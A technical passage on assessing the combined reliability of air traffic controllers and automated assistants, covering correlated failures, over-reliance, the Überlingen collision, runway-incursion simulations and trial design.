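The covariance measures how much the machine's and the controller's miss rates rise and fall together across classes of conflict. To calculate it, the assessor finds how far each miss rate is from its overall average for each class, multiplies the two differences, and averages the products over all conflicts. For easy conflicts, the machine's miss rate is 3.9 percentage points below its average and the controller's is 2.9 below. For hard conflicts, they are 35.1 and 26.1 points above.

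covariance: 0.9 × (−0.039 × −0.029) + 0.1 × (0.351 × 0.261) = 0.0102

Adding this 1.02% to the 0.19% gives 1.21% again. The two averages alone are not enough to calculate this figure, because they don't show which conflicts the controller and the machine each miss.

### What software engineers learned about independence

The theory comes from work on software. To protect a critical system against programming faults, engineers sometimes have separate teams write two or more versions of a program, in the hope that the versions will not fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review this approach in *Modeling software design diversity*. Diversity brings some gain in reliability, but complete independence "rarely, if ever, occurs in practice", so engineers cannot calculate the gain by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

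Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, supplied an explanation. Some inputs are harder than others for any programmer, so programs written by teams that never speak to each other still tend to fail on the same inputs. If both versions come from the same kind of process, they have the same pattern of difficulty, and the covariance becomes a variance:

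P(both fail) = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across inputs

A variance can't be negative, so in this model a pair can at best be as reliable as if its members failed independently, and this happens only if all inputs are equally difficult. Similarly, two controllers with the same strengths and weaknesses, each searching the display separately, would both miss 0.91% of the conflicts in the example, compared with 0.15% if their failures were independent.

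*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods, which may tend to fail on different inputs. This is closer to the situation of a controller and a machine. The covariance can then be smaller or even negative. If it is negative, the pair is more reliable than two independent versions would be, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out.

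This matters a good deal when choosing an assistant. The three machines below have the same average miss rate, and the controller searches equally carefully with each.

| Machine (illustrative) | Misses, easy | Misses, hard | Average | Both miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak where the controller is weak | 1% | 40% | 4.9% | 121 |
| More even | 4% | 13% | 4.9% | 43 |
| Slightly better on hard conflicts | 5% | 4% | 4.9% | 17 |

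With the last machine, the pair misses slightly fewer conflicts than the 19 that multiplication predicts. With a machine that missed 8% of easy conflicts and 10% of hard ones, a much worse average of 8.2%, the pair would still miss only 37. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, make the same argument about software for detecting cancer on breast X-rays. An algorithm that is especially good at detecting the cancers people find hardest could be very useful even if it were much worse at detecting most others.

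If a supplier publishes only an overall miss rate, the assessor can still work out a worst case, provided the controller's miss rate is known for each class of conflict. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* derives a bound of this kind for a safety system with one software channel and one hardware channel. In the sector, at worst, every conflict the machine misses is hard. The controller would miss 30% of those, so the pair would miss 30% of 4.9%, or 1.47%. This is not far above the true 1.21%, and is much safer to use in an assessment than 0.19%.

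### When the controller stops looking

So far we have assumed that the controller searches as if the machine weren't there. But a controller who has come to expect alerts may search less carefully when none appears, which is one form of over-reliance. Suppose that, of the conflicts the machine doesn't flag, the controller now misses 2% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones.

both miss: 0.9 × (1% × 2%) + 0.1 × (40% × 50%) = 2.02%

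The machine still helps, since the controller alone missed 3.9%, but about 30% of its benefit is lost. A controller who relies on the machine completely acts only on its alerts and misses everything it misses. The pair then misses 4.9%, more than the controller alone. The pair misses as many as the controller alone when the controller skips the search on about 73% of the occasions when the machine misses a conflict, and searches as carefully as before on the rest.

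These results assume that the controller acts on every genuine alert, which is optimistic for a tool with many false alarms. Without that assumption, the number of misses rises considerably. The machine gives an alert on 9,510 of every 10,000 conflicts. If the controller wrongly dismisses 2% of those alerts and doesn't notice the conflicts later, that adds 190 misses.

| Controller's search when the machine is silent | Missed per 10,000, every alert acted on | Missed per 10,000, 2% of genuine alerts dismissed |
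|---|---|---|
| As careful as before | 121 | 311 |
| Less careful | 202 | 392 |
| None | 490 | 680 |
| No machine at all | 390 | 390 |

A controller who searches less carefully might find half of the hard conflicts that the machine misses and dismiss 2% of genuine alerts. Neither habit would look alarming in an operations room, but together they make the assistant useless. The pair misses 392 conflicts, and the controller alone misses 390.

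The machine's accuracy is the same in every row that includes it, so the rates have to come from experiments with the two together.

### What the mammogram studies add

Strigini and colleagues encountered this problem in breast screening. A computer tool marks features on an X-ray that might indicate cancer, and a specialist, called a reader, then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. The tool is designed only to draw attention to features, and its suppliers discourage readers from treating an unmarked area as clear.

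Strigini and colleagues first tried a model in which the reader and the tool search separately, and the reader then judges everything either has found. This model corresponds to the 1.21% in the sector. They considered it unsafe to rely on, because nothing in a clinic ensures that readers search the film before they look at the tool's marks, and the marks may influence readers without their knowing it. Their second model makes no assumption about how the tool affects the reader. For each class of case, it needs only three numbers: how often the machine fails, how often the person fails when the machine has succeeded, and how often the person fails when the machine has failed.

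P(person fails) = P(person fails | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(person fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". The assessor applies the formula to each class and weights the results by how common each class is. Strigini and colleagues illustrate the formula with invented figures of realistic size for patients who have cancer.

| Class of case | Share in trial | Share in practice | Tool misses | Reader fails if tool succeeds | Reader fails if tool misses |
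|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 20% | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Overall, the reader and tool together miss 23.5% of cancers in the trial and 18.9% in practice, only because the mix of cases differs. Trials usually contain a high share of interesting cases, because otherwise they would take too long, and simulator exercises for controllers have the same problem. An assessor therefore needs the results for each class of case, to reweight them to the traffic of the real sector. Reweighting isn't a complete remedy, because people who meet many more problems than usual may become more alert, which changes the failure rates.

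The gap between the last two columns, 4 percentage points for easy cases and 50 for difficult ones, shows where a better tool would help. Cutting the tool's misses by 90% on easy cases lowers the overall failure rate in practice only from 18.9% to 18.7%, while doing the same on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. Even a perfect tool would leave it at 16.6%, because readers often make the wrong decision about a feature the tool has correctly marked. Developers may therefore achieve very little by improving whatever is easiest to improve.

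A large gap doesn't prove that the machine influences the person, as Strigini and colleagues warn. Suppose the sector's hard conflicts are a mixture, where the machine misses 10% and the controller 5% in one half, and the machine misses 70% and the controller 55% in the other. The averages are still 40% and 30%, and the controller pays no attention to the machine. Yet the controller misses 49% of the hard conflicts that the machine misses, because most of those come from the harder half. An observer would see almost exactly the 50% that over-reliance produced earlier. The pair's overall miss rate is 1.96%, also very close to the earlier 2.02%.

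A controller who misses a conflict by relying on the lack of an alert may need training or a different display, while one who misses it because it is very hard to detect needs a machine that can detect it. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how the same people perform on the same cases without the tool. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed a study with this design in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. In the study, 50 professionals interpreted 180 mammograms both with and without computer support. Povyakalo and colleagues used regression to estimate how the tool changed the probability of a wrong decision. They argue that computer aids can make some decisions worse, and that common methods of assessment may miss this.

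A comparison of averages can miss it. An aid that prevents errors in ten easy cases and causes errors in ten difficult ones has an average effect of zero, the same as an aid that everyone ignores.

Numbers like these also need support from observation. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues combined the statistical models with experiments on readers' decisions and ethnographic observation of how people used the tool. Rob Procter, one of the ethnographers, later studied how UK controllers learn where to trust their tools.

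Reading mammograms is only partly comparable to controlling air traffic. A mammogram reader makes one decision from a still picture, while a controller can look again half a minute later, and a colleague or pilot may speak up. The failure rates from mammography therefore don't apply to air traffic control, but an assessor can still measure the same three numbers in each class, as long as they set a time by which the controller must have noticed the conflict.

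### Good advice, bad advice

A machine that recommends solutions can also fail by detecting a conflict correctly but proposing a turn that leads to a loss of separation. The controller, in turn, can accept bad advice or reject good advice. The assessor should measure these two errors separately from missed conflicts because their causes and remedies differ.

For one class of conflict, let b be the probability that the recommendation is bad, a the probability that the controller accepts a bad one, and r the probability that the controller rejects a good one. Then:

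bad advice accepted = b × a

good advice rejected = (1 − b) × r

Rejecting good advice is harmless if the controller then finds another good solution. Let s be the probability that the controller's own solution is bad, and assume that s doesn't depend on what the machine proposed. The probability of ending up with a bad solution is:

b × a + b × (1 − a) × s + (1 − b) × r × s

Suppose the sector has the following rates, again illustrative.

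| Class | Bad advice (b) | Accepted if bad (a) | Rejected if good (r) | Own solution bad (s) | Bad solution with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5% | 20% | 5% | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| Hard | 10% | 60% | 20% | 5% | 7.1% |

On easy conflicts, the machine's advice is slightly worse than the controller's own solutions, but the two together do better than either alone because the controller catches most of the bad advice. On hard conflicts, the controller accepts most of the bad advice, and the two together do worse than the controller alone.

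Across all conflicts, the rate of bad solutions rises from 0.77% without advice to 0.81% with it. If the software could recognise hard conflicts in advance and the provider switched the advice off for them, the rate would fall to 0.60%.

Controllers in this example reject good advice on 6.3% of conflicts and accept bad advice on 0.69%. Accepting bad advice still causes more bad solutions, because it always produces one, while rejecting good advice leads to bad solutions on only 0.10% of conflicts. A manager who saw the 6.3% rejection rate and encouraged controllers to be less suspicious would therefore help only if they could accept more good advice without also accepting more bad advice.

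Multiplying averages gives the wrong result here for the same reason as before. The machine's advice is bad 1.45% of the time, and the controller accepts bad advice at a rate of 24%, averaged over all conflicts. The product is 0.35%, about half the true rate of accepted bad advice (0.69%), because bad advice is most common where the controller is least able to recognise it.

### Five levels of dependence

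Assessors often have no rates by class at all. Many then borrow the dependence model from THERP, which analysts designed for one human task following another, such as a technician's work and a colleague's check of it. Swain and Guttmann regard complete independence between two such people as most unusual. The analyst chooses one of five levels, each of which moves the second failure probability part of the way towards certainty:

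P(second fails | first fails) = d + (1 − d) × k

Here k is the probability of the second failure if the two failures are independent, and d is the degree of dependence between them. For the sector, with the machine failing first (4.9%) and the controller second (k = 3.9%), the levels of dependence give these results.

| THERP level | d | Controller misses, given that the machine has | Both miss, per 10,000 |
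|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 3.9% | 19 |
| Low | 5% | 8.7% | 43 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 17.6% | 86 |
| High | 50% | 52% | 255 |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 490 |

The true figure was 121 with a careful search, or a d of 22%, and 202 with a less careful search, or a d of 39%. Both values of d fall in the wide gap between moderate and high dependence. An analyst who chose low dependence, reasoning that a person and a computer have little in common, would estimate the joint miss rate at about a third of its true value with the careful search and a fifth with the less careful one.

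The levels look more precise than they are. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the values of 5%, 14.3% and 50% had no documented technical basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged the role of judgement, writing that no set rules separate the three middle levels and that analysts should use real data instead of the model where available. They also left out negative dependence because they considered it rare in a cooperative workplace, so the model can't represent a machine that is strong where the controller is weak.

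Yang and Park have begun to estimate d from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated nuclear plant. The researchers counted how often two related actions failed in the same trial. In the eight pairs they give as examples, d ranges from 20% to 100%. This suggests that 5% may often be too low, but the evidence is very limited. Each pair has only 12 to 16 trials, and six of the eight estimates depend on a single trial in which both actions failed. With so few failures, the estimate is almost always either zero or large. If the first action fails four times, for example, one joint failure implies a d of about 25%.

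Other researchers are moving away from fixed levels of dependence. Under NRC guidance, the analyst first checks whether two actions are independent or completely dependent. If they are neither, the analyst models how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) uses a network of linked probabilities instead of a fixed level or multiplier. Both approaches require the analyst to explain why two failures would occur together, which is usually more useful than choosing between "low" and "moderate".

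### A shared cause at Überlingen

The controller and the machine can fail at the same time because of conditions in the operations room, as well as because the traffic is difficult. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing tracks, under the control of the centre in Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes how planned maintenance that night degraded the controller's tools while adding to the controller's workload.

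Technicians were changing the layout of the sectors in the centre's computers. About 20 minutes before the collision, they switched the radar display to a fallback mode that did not automatically match new radar targets to flight plans or show the visual conflict alert. The controller knew that fallback mode required a separation of 7 nautical miles instead of 5, but did not know that the visual alert was gone. The technicians also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres.

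A second controller had gone to rest, a night-time habit that management had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was covering the whole airspace from one workstation when a delayed Airbus needed guidance into Friedrichshafen, which meant using another workstation with its own radio frequency and a different map scale. The controller tried to telephone Friedrichshafen, but the backup telephone system failed too, and dealing with that took attention away from the two aircraft at 36,000 feet.

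The investigators concluded that the visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, leaving ample time for a routine instruction. Controllers in Karlsruhe, the neighbouring German centre, got an alert on their own system about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, but couldn't get through. Zurich's audible alert was still working and sounded once, 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

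By then the controller had noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. The cockpit systems issued their own advisories, telling the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. According to simulations that BFU cites, the aircraft would have stayed safely apart if both crews had followed the advisories. The controller's late instruction was a reasonable attempt to restore separation, but it contributed to the failure of the next barrier, the cockpit advisories.

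An analyst drawing a barrier diagram could have counted the controller, the visual alert, the neighbouring centre and the cockpit systems as four separate protections. The maintenance work impaired the first three together, and the controller's late response then affected the fourth. An analyst can't estimate a covariance from one accident, because other nights with the same weaknesses may have passed without incident. But the report is strong evidence that such a shared cause exists, because it traces each effect to the same planned work.

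An assessor can include a shared cause by treating it as another class of case. Suppose maintenance takes up 1% of operating time. In normal conditions, the alert fails on 1% of conflicts and the controller misses 1%. During maintenance, the alert is off and the controller misses 20%. The yearly averages are about 2% for the alert and 1.2% for the controller, and multiplying them gives 2.4 joint failures per 10,000 conflicts. The true figure is 21, and 20 of those occur during maintenance.

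Making the alert ten times as reliable in normal conditions would lower the total only from 21 to 20. Keeping a second controller at the desk during maintenance would lower the total from 21 to 6 if it cut the miss rate during maintenance from 20% to 5%.

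## Measuring a contribution by removing the person from a simulation

The miss rates used so far don't model how events unfold over time. They treat a controller as either noticing a conflict in time or not, and the analyst has to know beforehand how often each happens. On a runway, a danger can develop and end within half a minute, so whether the controller is in time depends on what the pilots do in the same few seconds. Agent-based dynamic risk modelling accounts for this by simulating everyone involved, moment by moment, a very large number of times. The analyst can also do what no airport could, which is to remove the controller, run the same dangerous situation again and count the extra collisions.

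### How the simulation works

The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR developed a method of this kind called TOPAZ (Traffic Organization and Perturbation AnalyZer). Blom, Stroeve and de Jong explain in *Safety Risk Assessment by Monte Carlo Simulation of Complex Safety Critical Operations* that a TOPAZ assessment begins with hazards and scenarios, as most assessments do, and uses simulation only where experts can't judge how often something will happen. In their example, a departure runway that taxiing aircraft sometimes cross, the assessment produced nine dangerous scenarios, and expert judgement was not accurate enough for three of them.

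An agent in the model is a person or a technical system. Each agent has its own picture of where the others are, what state they are in and what they are about to do. For a machine, the picture is the data it holds. Agents update their pictures by looking, listening or receiving data, and a picture can be wrong. One hazard on NLR's list was that maintenance staff switch off the runway alert system without telling the controllers, a situation much like that of the controller at Überlingen. In the model, the alerts then stop but the controller's picture doesn't change, so the simulated controller takes the lack of alerts to mean that all is safe.

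The simulated people also have limited capacity. Looking out, talking on the radio and coordinating with a colleague compete for their time, and under pressure they may switch to a hastier way of working. The analyst gives each task a range of durations, based on observation, simulator sessions and interviews.

A Monte Carlo simulation then runs the scenario many times with different random values for when the taxiing aircraft sets off, when its pilot looks up, and how long a radio call takes. The share of runs that end in a collision is the estimated probability of a collision.

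Collisions are so rare that this would take far too long if every run began with an ordinary take-off. In the runway example, the model's total risk is 7.1 collisions per billion take-offs, so the analyst would need about 14 billion runs to see 100 of them. TOPAZ therefore splits the risk into parts:

collision risk = P(dangerous starting condition) × P(collision | dangerous starting condition)

The analyst estimates the first part separately and simulates only the second. If 1.7 in 10,000 runs that start with the dangerous condition end in a collision, about 600,000 runs should produce 100 collisions. NLR splits the risk further by the size of each aircraft and by whether the alerts, the radio and the lights at the crossing are working.

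### A pilot who doesn't know there is a runway ahead

*Human performance modelling for accident risk assessment of active runway crossing operation* (Stroeve and Blom, 2005) works through one of the three difficult scenarios. An aircraft is taking off with permission while another crosses without permission 1,000 metres from the start of the runway. The crossing has a stopbar, a row of lights that the controller operates. The controller watches from the tower in good visibility and has two alerts, one for an aircraft that passes an active stopbar and one for an aircraft that gets too close to the runway during a take-off.

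Anyone who notices the danger can act. The departing pilot brakes if there is room to stop. The taxiing pilot stops unless the aircraft is already too close to the middle of the runway. The controller tells both pilots to hold.

The taxiing pilot may have made either of two errors.

| What the taxiing pilot believes | How often, per 100,000 take-offs | Collisions per 10,000 such errors | Collisions per billion take-offs |
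|---|---|---|---|
| "This is an ordinary taxiway" | 3.5 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| "This is a runway and I may cross it" | 20 | 0.055 | 1.1 |

Stroeve and Blom assumed that pilots wrongly believe they have permission to cross a runway almost six times as often as they are lost. The mistaken belief still carries less than a fifth of the risk, because a pilot who knows there is a runway ahead looks for traffic. An airport that only counted unauthorized crossings would probably address the less dangerous kind first.

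### Switching people off one at a time

Stroeve and Blom then reran the lost-pilot scenario with different people no longer watching for traffic. The figures are the probability of a collision once the error has occurred.

| Who is not watching | Tower alerts on | Tower alerts off |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is watching | 0.00017 | 0.00022 |
| Runway controller | 0.00023 | 0.00023 |
| Pilot taking off | 0.00040 | 0.0017 |
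| Taxiing pilot | 0.0094 | 0.011 |
| All three | 0.089 | Not given separately |

If nobody watches, the aircraft collide about 9 times in 100 and otherwise miss each other by luck. With everyone watching, the risk of collision is about 500 times lower.

Dividing each figure in the middle column by 0.00017 gives the factor by which the collision risk rises when that person is removed from the simulation. The factor is about 1.35 for the controller, 2.4 for the pilot taking off, and 55 for the taxiing pilot, who made the initial mistake but is also best placed to prevent the collision.

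The alerts make little difference when everyone is watching, since the risk without them is only 1.3 times as high as with them. If the pilot taking off isn't watching, the risk without alerts is more than four times as high as with them. If the controller isn't watching, the alerts make no difference, because they go only to the controller.

This means the credit cannot be divided between the controller and the alerts. Removing the controller adds 0.00006 to the risk, and removing the alerts adds 0.00005, but removing both adds only 0.00006 rather than 0.00011. When both pilots are watching, the alerts reduce risk only through the controller, and nearly all of the controller's small contribution depends on the alerts. A controller's contribution is therefore specific to the arrangement of people and equipment in which it is measured.

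The figure of 1.35 also measures only part of the controller's contribution to runway safety. The simulation begins after the error, and the error's frequency stays at 3.5 per 100,000 take-offs in every row. Controllers help keep that frequency low by giving clear taxi instructions, operating the stopbars and correcting crews who sound lost. The experiment removes only the controller's response to the error, in one scenario, at one crossing, on a clear day.

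### Two measures of importance

Reliability engineers have standard measures for how much one part matters to a system. Two of them fit this experiment well. If R is the risk:

Birnbaum importance = R(part has failed) − R(part is working)

risk achievement worth = R(part has failed) ÷ R(as things normally are)

If "normally" means that everyone is watching, the ratio of 1.35 is the controller's risk achievement worth and the ratio of 55 is the taxiing pilot's. The Birnbaum importance is 0.00006 for the controller and 0.0092 for the pilot.

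The two measures answer different questions, and the difference shows once people are allowed to be inattentive some of the time. Suppose the taxiing pilot is looking down at a chart on 10% of occasions (an illustrative figure) while everyone else watches. The normal risk is then:

0.9 × 0.00017 + 0.1 × 0.0094 = 0.0011

The pilot's risk achievement worth falls from 55 to about 8.6, but only because the normal risk is already higher. The lookout is just as valuable as before. The Birnbaum importance, which directly measures the value of an improvement, is still 0.0092, so each percentage point less inattention lowers the risk by 0.000092. Halving the pilot's inattention to 5% would cut the risk by 42%. If the controller were instead inattentive 10% of the time, halving that would cut the risk by less than 2%.

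Both measures change only one part at a time, so they are misleading about parts that back each other up. *Agent-based modeling and simulation of emergent behavior in air transportation* covers all sixteen combinations of each of the two pilots watching or not, the controller looking out or not, and the alerts being on or off. In that version, a controller who isn't looking out can still respond to an alert. These are the approximate results when the taxiing pilot is watching and the pilot taking off is not. They differ slightly from the 2005 figures.

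| | Alerts on | Alerts off |
|---|---|---|
| Controller looks out | 0.0003 | 0.0021 |
| Controller only responds to alerts | 0.0004 | 0.018 |

With the alerts on, the controller's lookout seems to add almost nothing. A manager who saw only that column might give the controller another task. If the alerts then failed, the risk would be 0.018 instead of 0.0021, more than eight times as high. Anyone who tests an assistant only on days when it is working, and concludes that the controller adds little, makes the same mistake.

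### Why the experts expected more from the controller

Before the simulation, NLR had asked pilots and controllers how likely they were to prevent a collision in this scenario. According to Stroeve and Blom, the pilots and controllers overestimated the tower controller's part in particular, because it is hard to judge how several people's actions fit together in time. Blom and colleagues report that the simulated controller noticed a good share of the conflicts, but many of the controller's instructions concerned conflicts that the pilots had already solved, and many others came too late for the pilots to use.

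An example with illustrative numbers shows how an honest estimate can go wrong. Half of the aircraft that cross the stopbar by mistake are taxiing slowly and can stop safely up to 12 seconds later. The other half are taxiing fast and have only 6 seconds. The taxiing pilot notices the danger within the first 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely. The controller has to see the aircraft, decide and speak, so the instruction takes effect between 6 and 16 seconds after the aircraft crosses.

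| Crossing aircraft | Pilot too late | Controller too late | Both too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Fast | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Average | 20% | 70% | 20% |

In this example, the controller's instruction would come in time in 30% of cases, but it prevents no collisions because the pilot would have stopped without it in all of those cases.

An analyst who enters the two averages in a chain of barriers gets 20% × 70%, or 14%, instead of the correct 20%, and wrongly credits the controller with preventing three collisions in every ten. The error comes from the dependence described in the previous section, which arises here because the speed of the taxiing aircraft sets the same deadline for both people.

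NLR later made the comparison on a real assessment. In *Contrasting safety assessments of a runway incursion scenario*, Stroeve, Blom and Bakker (2013) assessed one scenario with both an agent-based model and an event tree, which follows a starting event through successive branches of success and failure. The two methods differed considerably on how much each person and system mattered. Stroeve (2016) reports in a magazine article, *Runway collision risk*, that the event tree gave a considerably lower collision risk, and attributes this to the event tree ignoring how the contributions of the pilots, the controller and the alerts depend on each other.

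Event trees can still work in principle. An analyst who split the example into slow and fast crossings would also get 20% from a tree. But it is hard to know which split matters, and to find probabilities for each branch that account for what everyone else is doing. Experts can't easily supply these probabilities. They are much better at estimating how long it takes to make a radio call, which is the kind of question Stroeve and Blom recommend asking them.

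"Overestimated" here also means higher than in NLR's own model. Nobody has measured the controller's true contribution in enough real incursions to show whether the estimate was too high. The argument about timing is persuasive without such measurements, but the size of the overestimate depends on the model.

### Fog changes the answer

Good visibility favours the pilots, because they can see each other. Stroeve also gives results for reduced visibility, in which pilots can see between 400 and 1,500 metres along the runway. The figures are again for a crew that is lost and starts to cross the runway. The figures for the alerts are calculated from the risk reductions he reports.

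| Who gets an alert | Good visibility | Reduced visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200 |
| The controller | Almost the same | 1 in 760 |
| The controller and both crews | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 6,200 |

Without alerts, a collision is 25 times as likely in fog as on a clear day. The controller's alert hardly reduces the risk on a clear day, but in fog it cuts the risk by a factor of 3.8, because the pilots are much less likely to have solved the problem already.

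An assessment limited to typical weather would miss most of this benefit. Suppose 5% of take-offs happen in reduced visibility and crews get lost equally often in good and reduced visibility, which understates the risk in fog. Without alerts, that 5% of take-offs accounts for 57% of the risk. An alert for the controller lowers total risk by about 42%, even if it has no effect on the other 95%.

Alerts in the cockpit do better in both conditions because they save the seconds the controller needs to react and speak, and they still work if the controller's instruction is wrong. A collision is slightly less likely in reduced visibility with cockpit alerts than on a clear day without alerts. The model includes a probability that people fail to notice a warning, but the LaGuardia fire truck, which set off while the red entrance lights were lit, is a reason to be careful about how large that probability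 should be.

### How far to trust the model

The simulation's results depend on its builders' assumptions, and the most questionable one is that everyone else behaves the same when one person is removed. When the controller is removed, the simulated pilots look out exactly as often as before. Real pilots would probably look harder if they knew that nobody in the tower was watching, and might look a little less if they knew that the tower had a new alert.

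Even a very small change of this second kind would matter. With everyone watching, the tower alerts lower the risk by 0.00005, while a taxiing pilot who stops looking out raises it by 0.0092. If the alerts led taxiing pilots to stop looking out on 1 occasion in 185, the added risk would cancel the benefit. Nothing in the NLR studies suggests that this happens, and taxiing crews may not even know what alerts a tower has, but a model with fixed lookout habits could not show the effect if it existed.

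The figures are also subject to sampling error. If each came from a million runs, 0.00017 and 0.00023 would represent about 170 and 230 collisions. The ratio between them could then be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.65, and the difference between 0.00022 and 0.00023 could be due to chance alone. More runs would solve this problem but would not correct wrong assumptions.

*Structured assessment of bias and uncertainty in Monte Carlo simulated accident risk* (Everdij, Blom and Stroeve, 2006) describes an NLR procedure for listing every known difference between a model and reality and estimating how each affects the result. Its example is a model of two streams of en-route traffic flying in opposite directions at the same level, which contained 162 assumptions. Of these, 89 were numerical values, and the rest concerned the structure of the model, calculation shortcuts, hazards left out and the way the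 airspace works.

For a numerical value, the analyst estimates how far off it may be and how sensitive the risk is to it. If the true value is b times the assumed one and the sensitivity is s, the true risk is about bˢ times the simulated one. For any other assumption, the analyst estimates the probability p that it is false and the factor q by which the risk would then change:

correction factor = 1 + p × (q − 1)

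For example, the model had no short-term conflict alert, although real sectors usually have one. On the scale that Everdij and colleagues used, this assumption is false with a probability of about 0.8, and if it is false, the true risk is lower than the modelled risk by a factor of about 2.25. The correction factor is 1 + 0.8 × (1/2.25 − 1), or 0.56.

After all the corrections, they expected the true risk to be 3.5 times lower than the simulated one. The 95% interval ran from 12.2 times below that estimate to 4.5 times above it, so its two ends differ by a factor of 55. The interval is probably still too narrow, because assumptions about structure can shift the estimate but not widen the interval, and because many of the inputs are expert judgements.

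Stroeve and Blom left this step for a follow-up study, so the 2005 runway figures describe only the model so far. Comparing two runs of the same model removes some of the error, as it does with other risk estimates, but not errors in how the model represents the person being removed. If real controllers react a few seconds faster than simulated ones, the ratio of 1.35 could be quite different. The taxiing pilot's ratio of 55 is a much more robust finding, because it would still be large if it were wrong by a factor of three.

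Collisions are too rare to check the final number against. At 7.1 collisions per billion take-offs, an airport with 200,000 take-offs a year would have one about every 700 years. Less serious incursions are a more practical test. Stroeve, Som and colleagues (2016) report that the United States recorded about a thousand a year between 2008 and 2013, of which only 1.2% fell into the two most severe categories. Those categories depend largely on how close the aircraft came, and so on whether another aircraft happened to be nearby. Stroeve proposes rating each incursion by the collision risk of its scenario instead. A provider could then learn from all thousand events rather than about a dozen, although the ratings would be only as good as the model that produced them. The same records could also help to test the model, by showing whether real pilots stop before the controller speaks as often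 as simulated pilots do.

Most of the tests published so far, including the comparison with event trees, come from the laboratory that built the method. The CoMSES catalogue of simulation models lists a mathematical description of the model that Stroeve and colleagues used in 2013, but no code. Another team would have to rebuild the model before checking the results.

### Adding an assistant as another agent

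An assistant fits into this kind of model because its representation of the traffic can also be wrong. *Safety assessment of a future taxi into position and hold operation* (Stroeve, van Doorn and Bakker, 2013), an NLR study, gives an example with automation that acts by itself. In the planned procedure it models, an aircraft enters the runway as soon as the one before has passed. Equipment switches off the stopbar automatically at that moment, and both crews can see the traffic and any alerts on a cockpit display.

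In one of the modelled failures, a false radar track shows the landing aircraft as already past the waiting one when it is still approaching. If the equipment acts on that track, it switches the stopbar off too early. As soon as the simulated pilots see the stopbar go off, they intend to enter the runway. The runway alerts also use surveillance data, so the same false track could both switch off the stopbar and prevent the alert. It would be a shared cause of failure, like the maintenance work at Überlingen. In the simulation, whether the crews survive this depends on what they can see out of the window, and therefore on the weather.

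To simulate an AI assistant that advises a controller, the analyst would need to specify how long the assistant takes to give advice, how often it is wrong in each class of conflict, and what the controller does while waiting for the advice and after receiving it. The analyst would then run the same traffic with the controller and the assistant together, with each alone, and with neither. The two-by-two table of lookout and alerts shows why all four runs are necessary. Runs with the assistant on and off would show its value to today's controller, but not what would happen if it failed after the controller had come to depend on it.

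The simulated people in such a model must vary as much as real people do. In work on airborne collision avoidance, Stroeve argues that developers have relied on huge numbers of simulated encounters but given little attention to sensor errors and differences in how pilots respond. An assistant would look better than it is if it were tested with a simulated controller who always read its advice promptly and always spotted the bad advice.

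A model can at least show which of these habits matter most. The analyst varies one habit at a time, such as how often the controller looks out when the assistant is silent, and sees how much the collision risk changes. If a small change in a habit has a large effect, its value has to be measured in trials with real controllers rather than guessed.

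## Testing controllers with an imperfect assistant

The easiest trial to run puts controllers in a simulator with an assistant that works. This can show whether they like the tool and find conflicts sooner with it. But the calculations for person and machine together depend on how often controllers miss a conflict that the assistant has also missed, and how often they accept bad advice. To measure those rates, researchers have to make the assistant fail on purpose.

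### Four conditions

A full trial puts the same controllers through four conditions. For BAW123 and AEU666, they might look like this.

| Condition | What happens | What it measures, compared with the controller alone |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | The controller has to find the crossing unaided | Nothing (this is the baseline) |
| Assistant correct | It flags the pair, or proposes 33,000 feet for BAW123 | The benefit when the assistant is right |
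| Assistant wrong or silent | It shows nothing, or proposes a turn towards a third aircraft | The harm when it is wrong |
| Assistant suddenly lost | It shuts down while the two aircraft are converging | The harm when it stops working |

Conflicts the assistant fails to flag and bad advice it gives need separate test cases, because a controller can be good at finding unflagged conflicts and poor at rejecting a suggested turn that is plausible but wrong.

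The conflicts have to be equally hard in every condition, or differences in performance could come from the traffic rather than the assistant. The simplest way to ensure this is to reuse the same conflicts with their surface details changed. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues matched most aircraft pairs across conditions by speed and distance, then changed the callsigns, the order and the direction of approach so that participants would not recognise them. Half the participants should also start with the assistant and half without it, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally.

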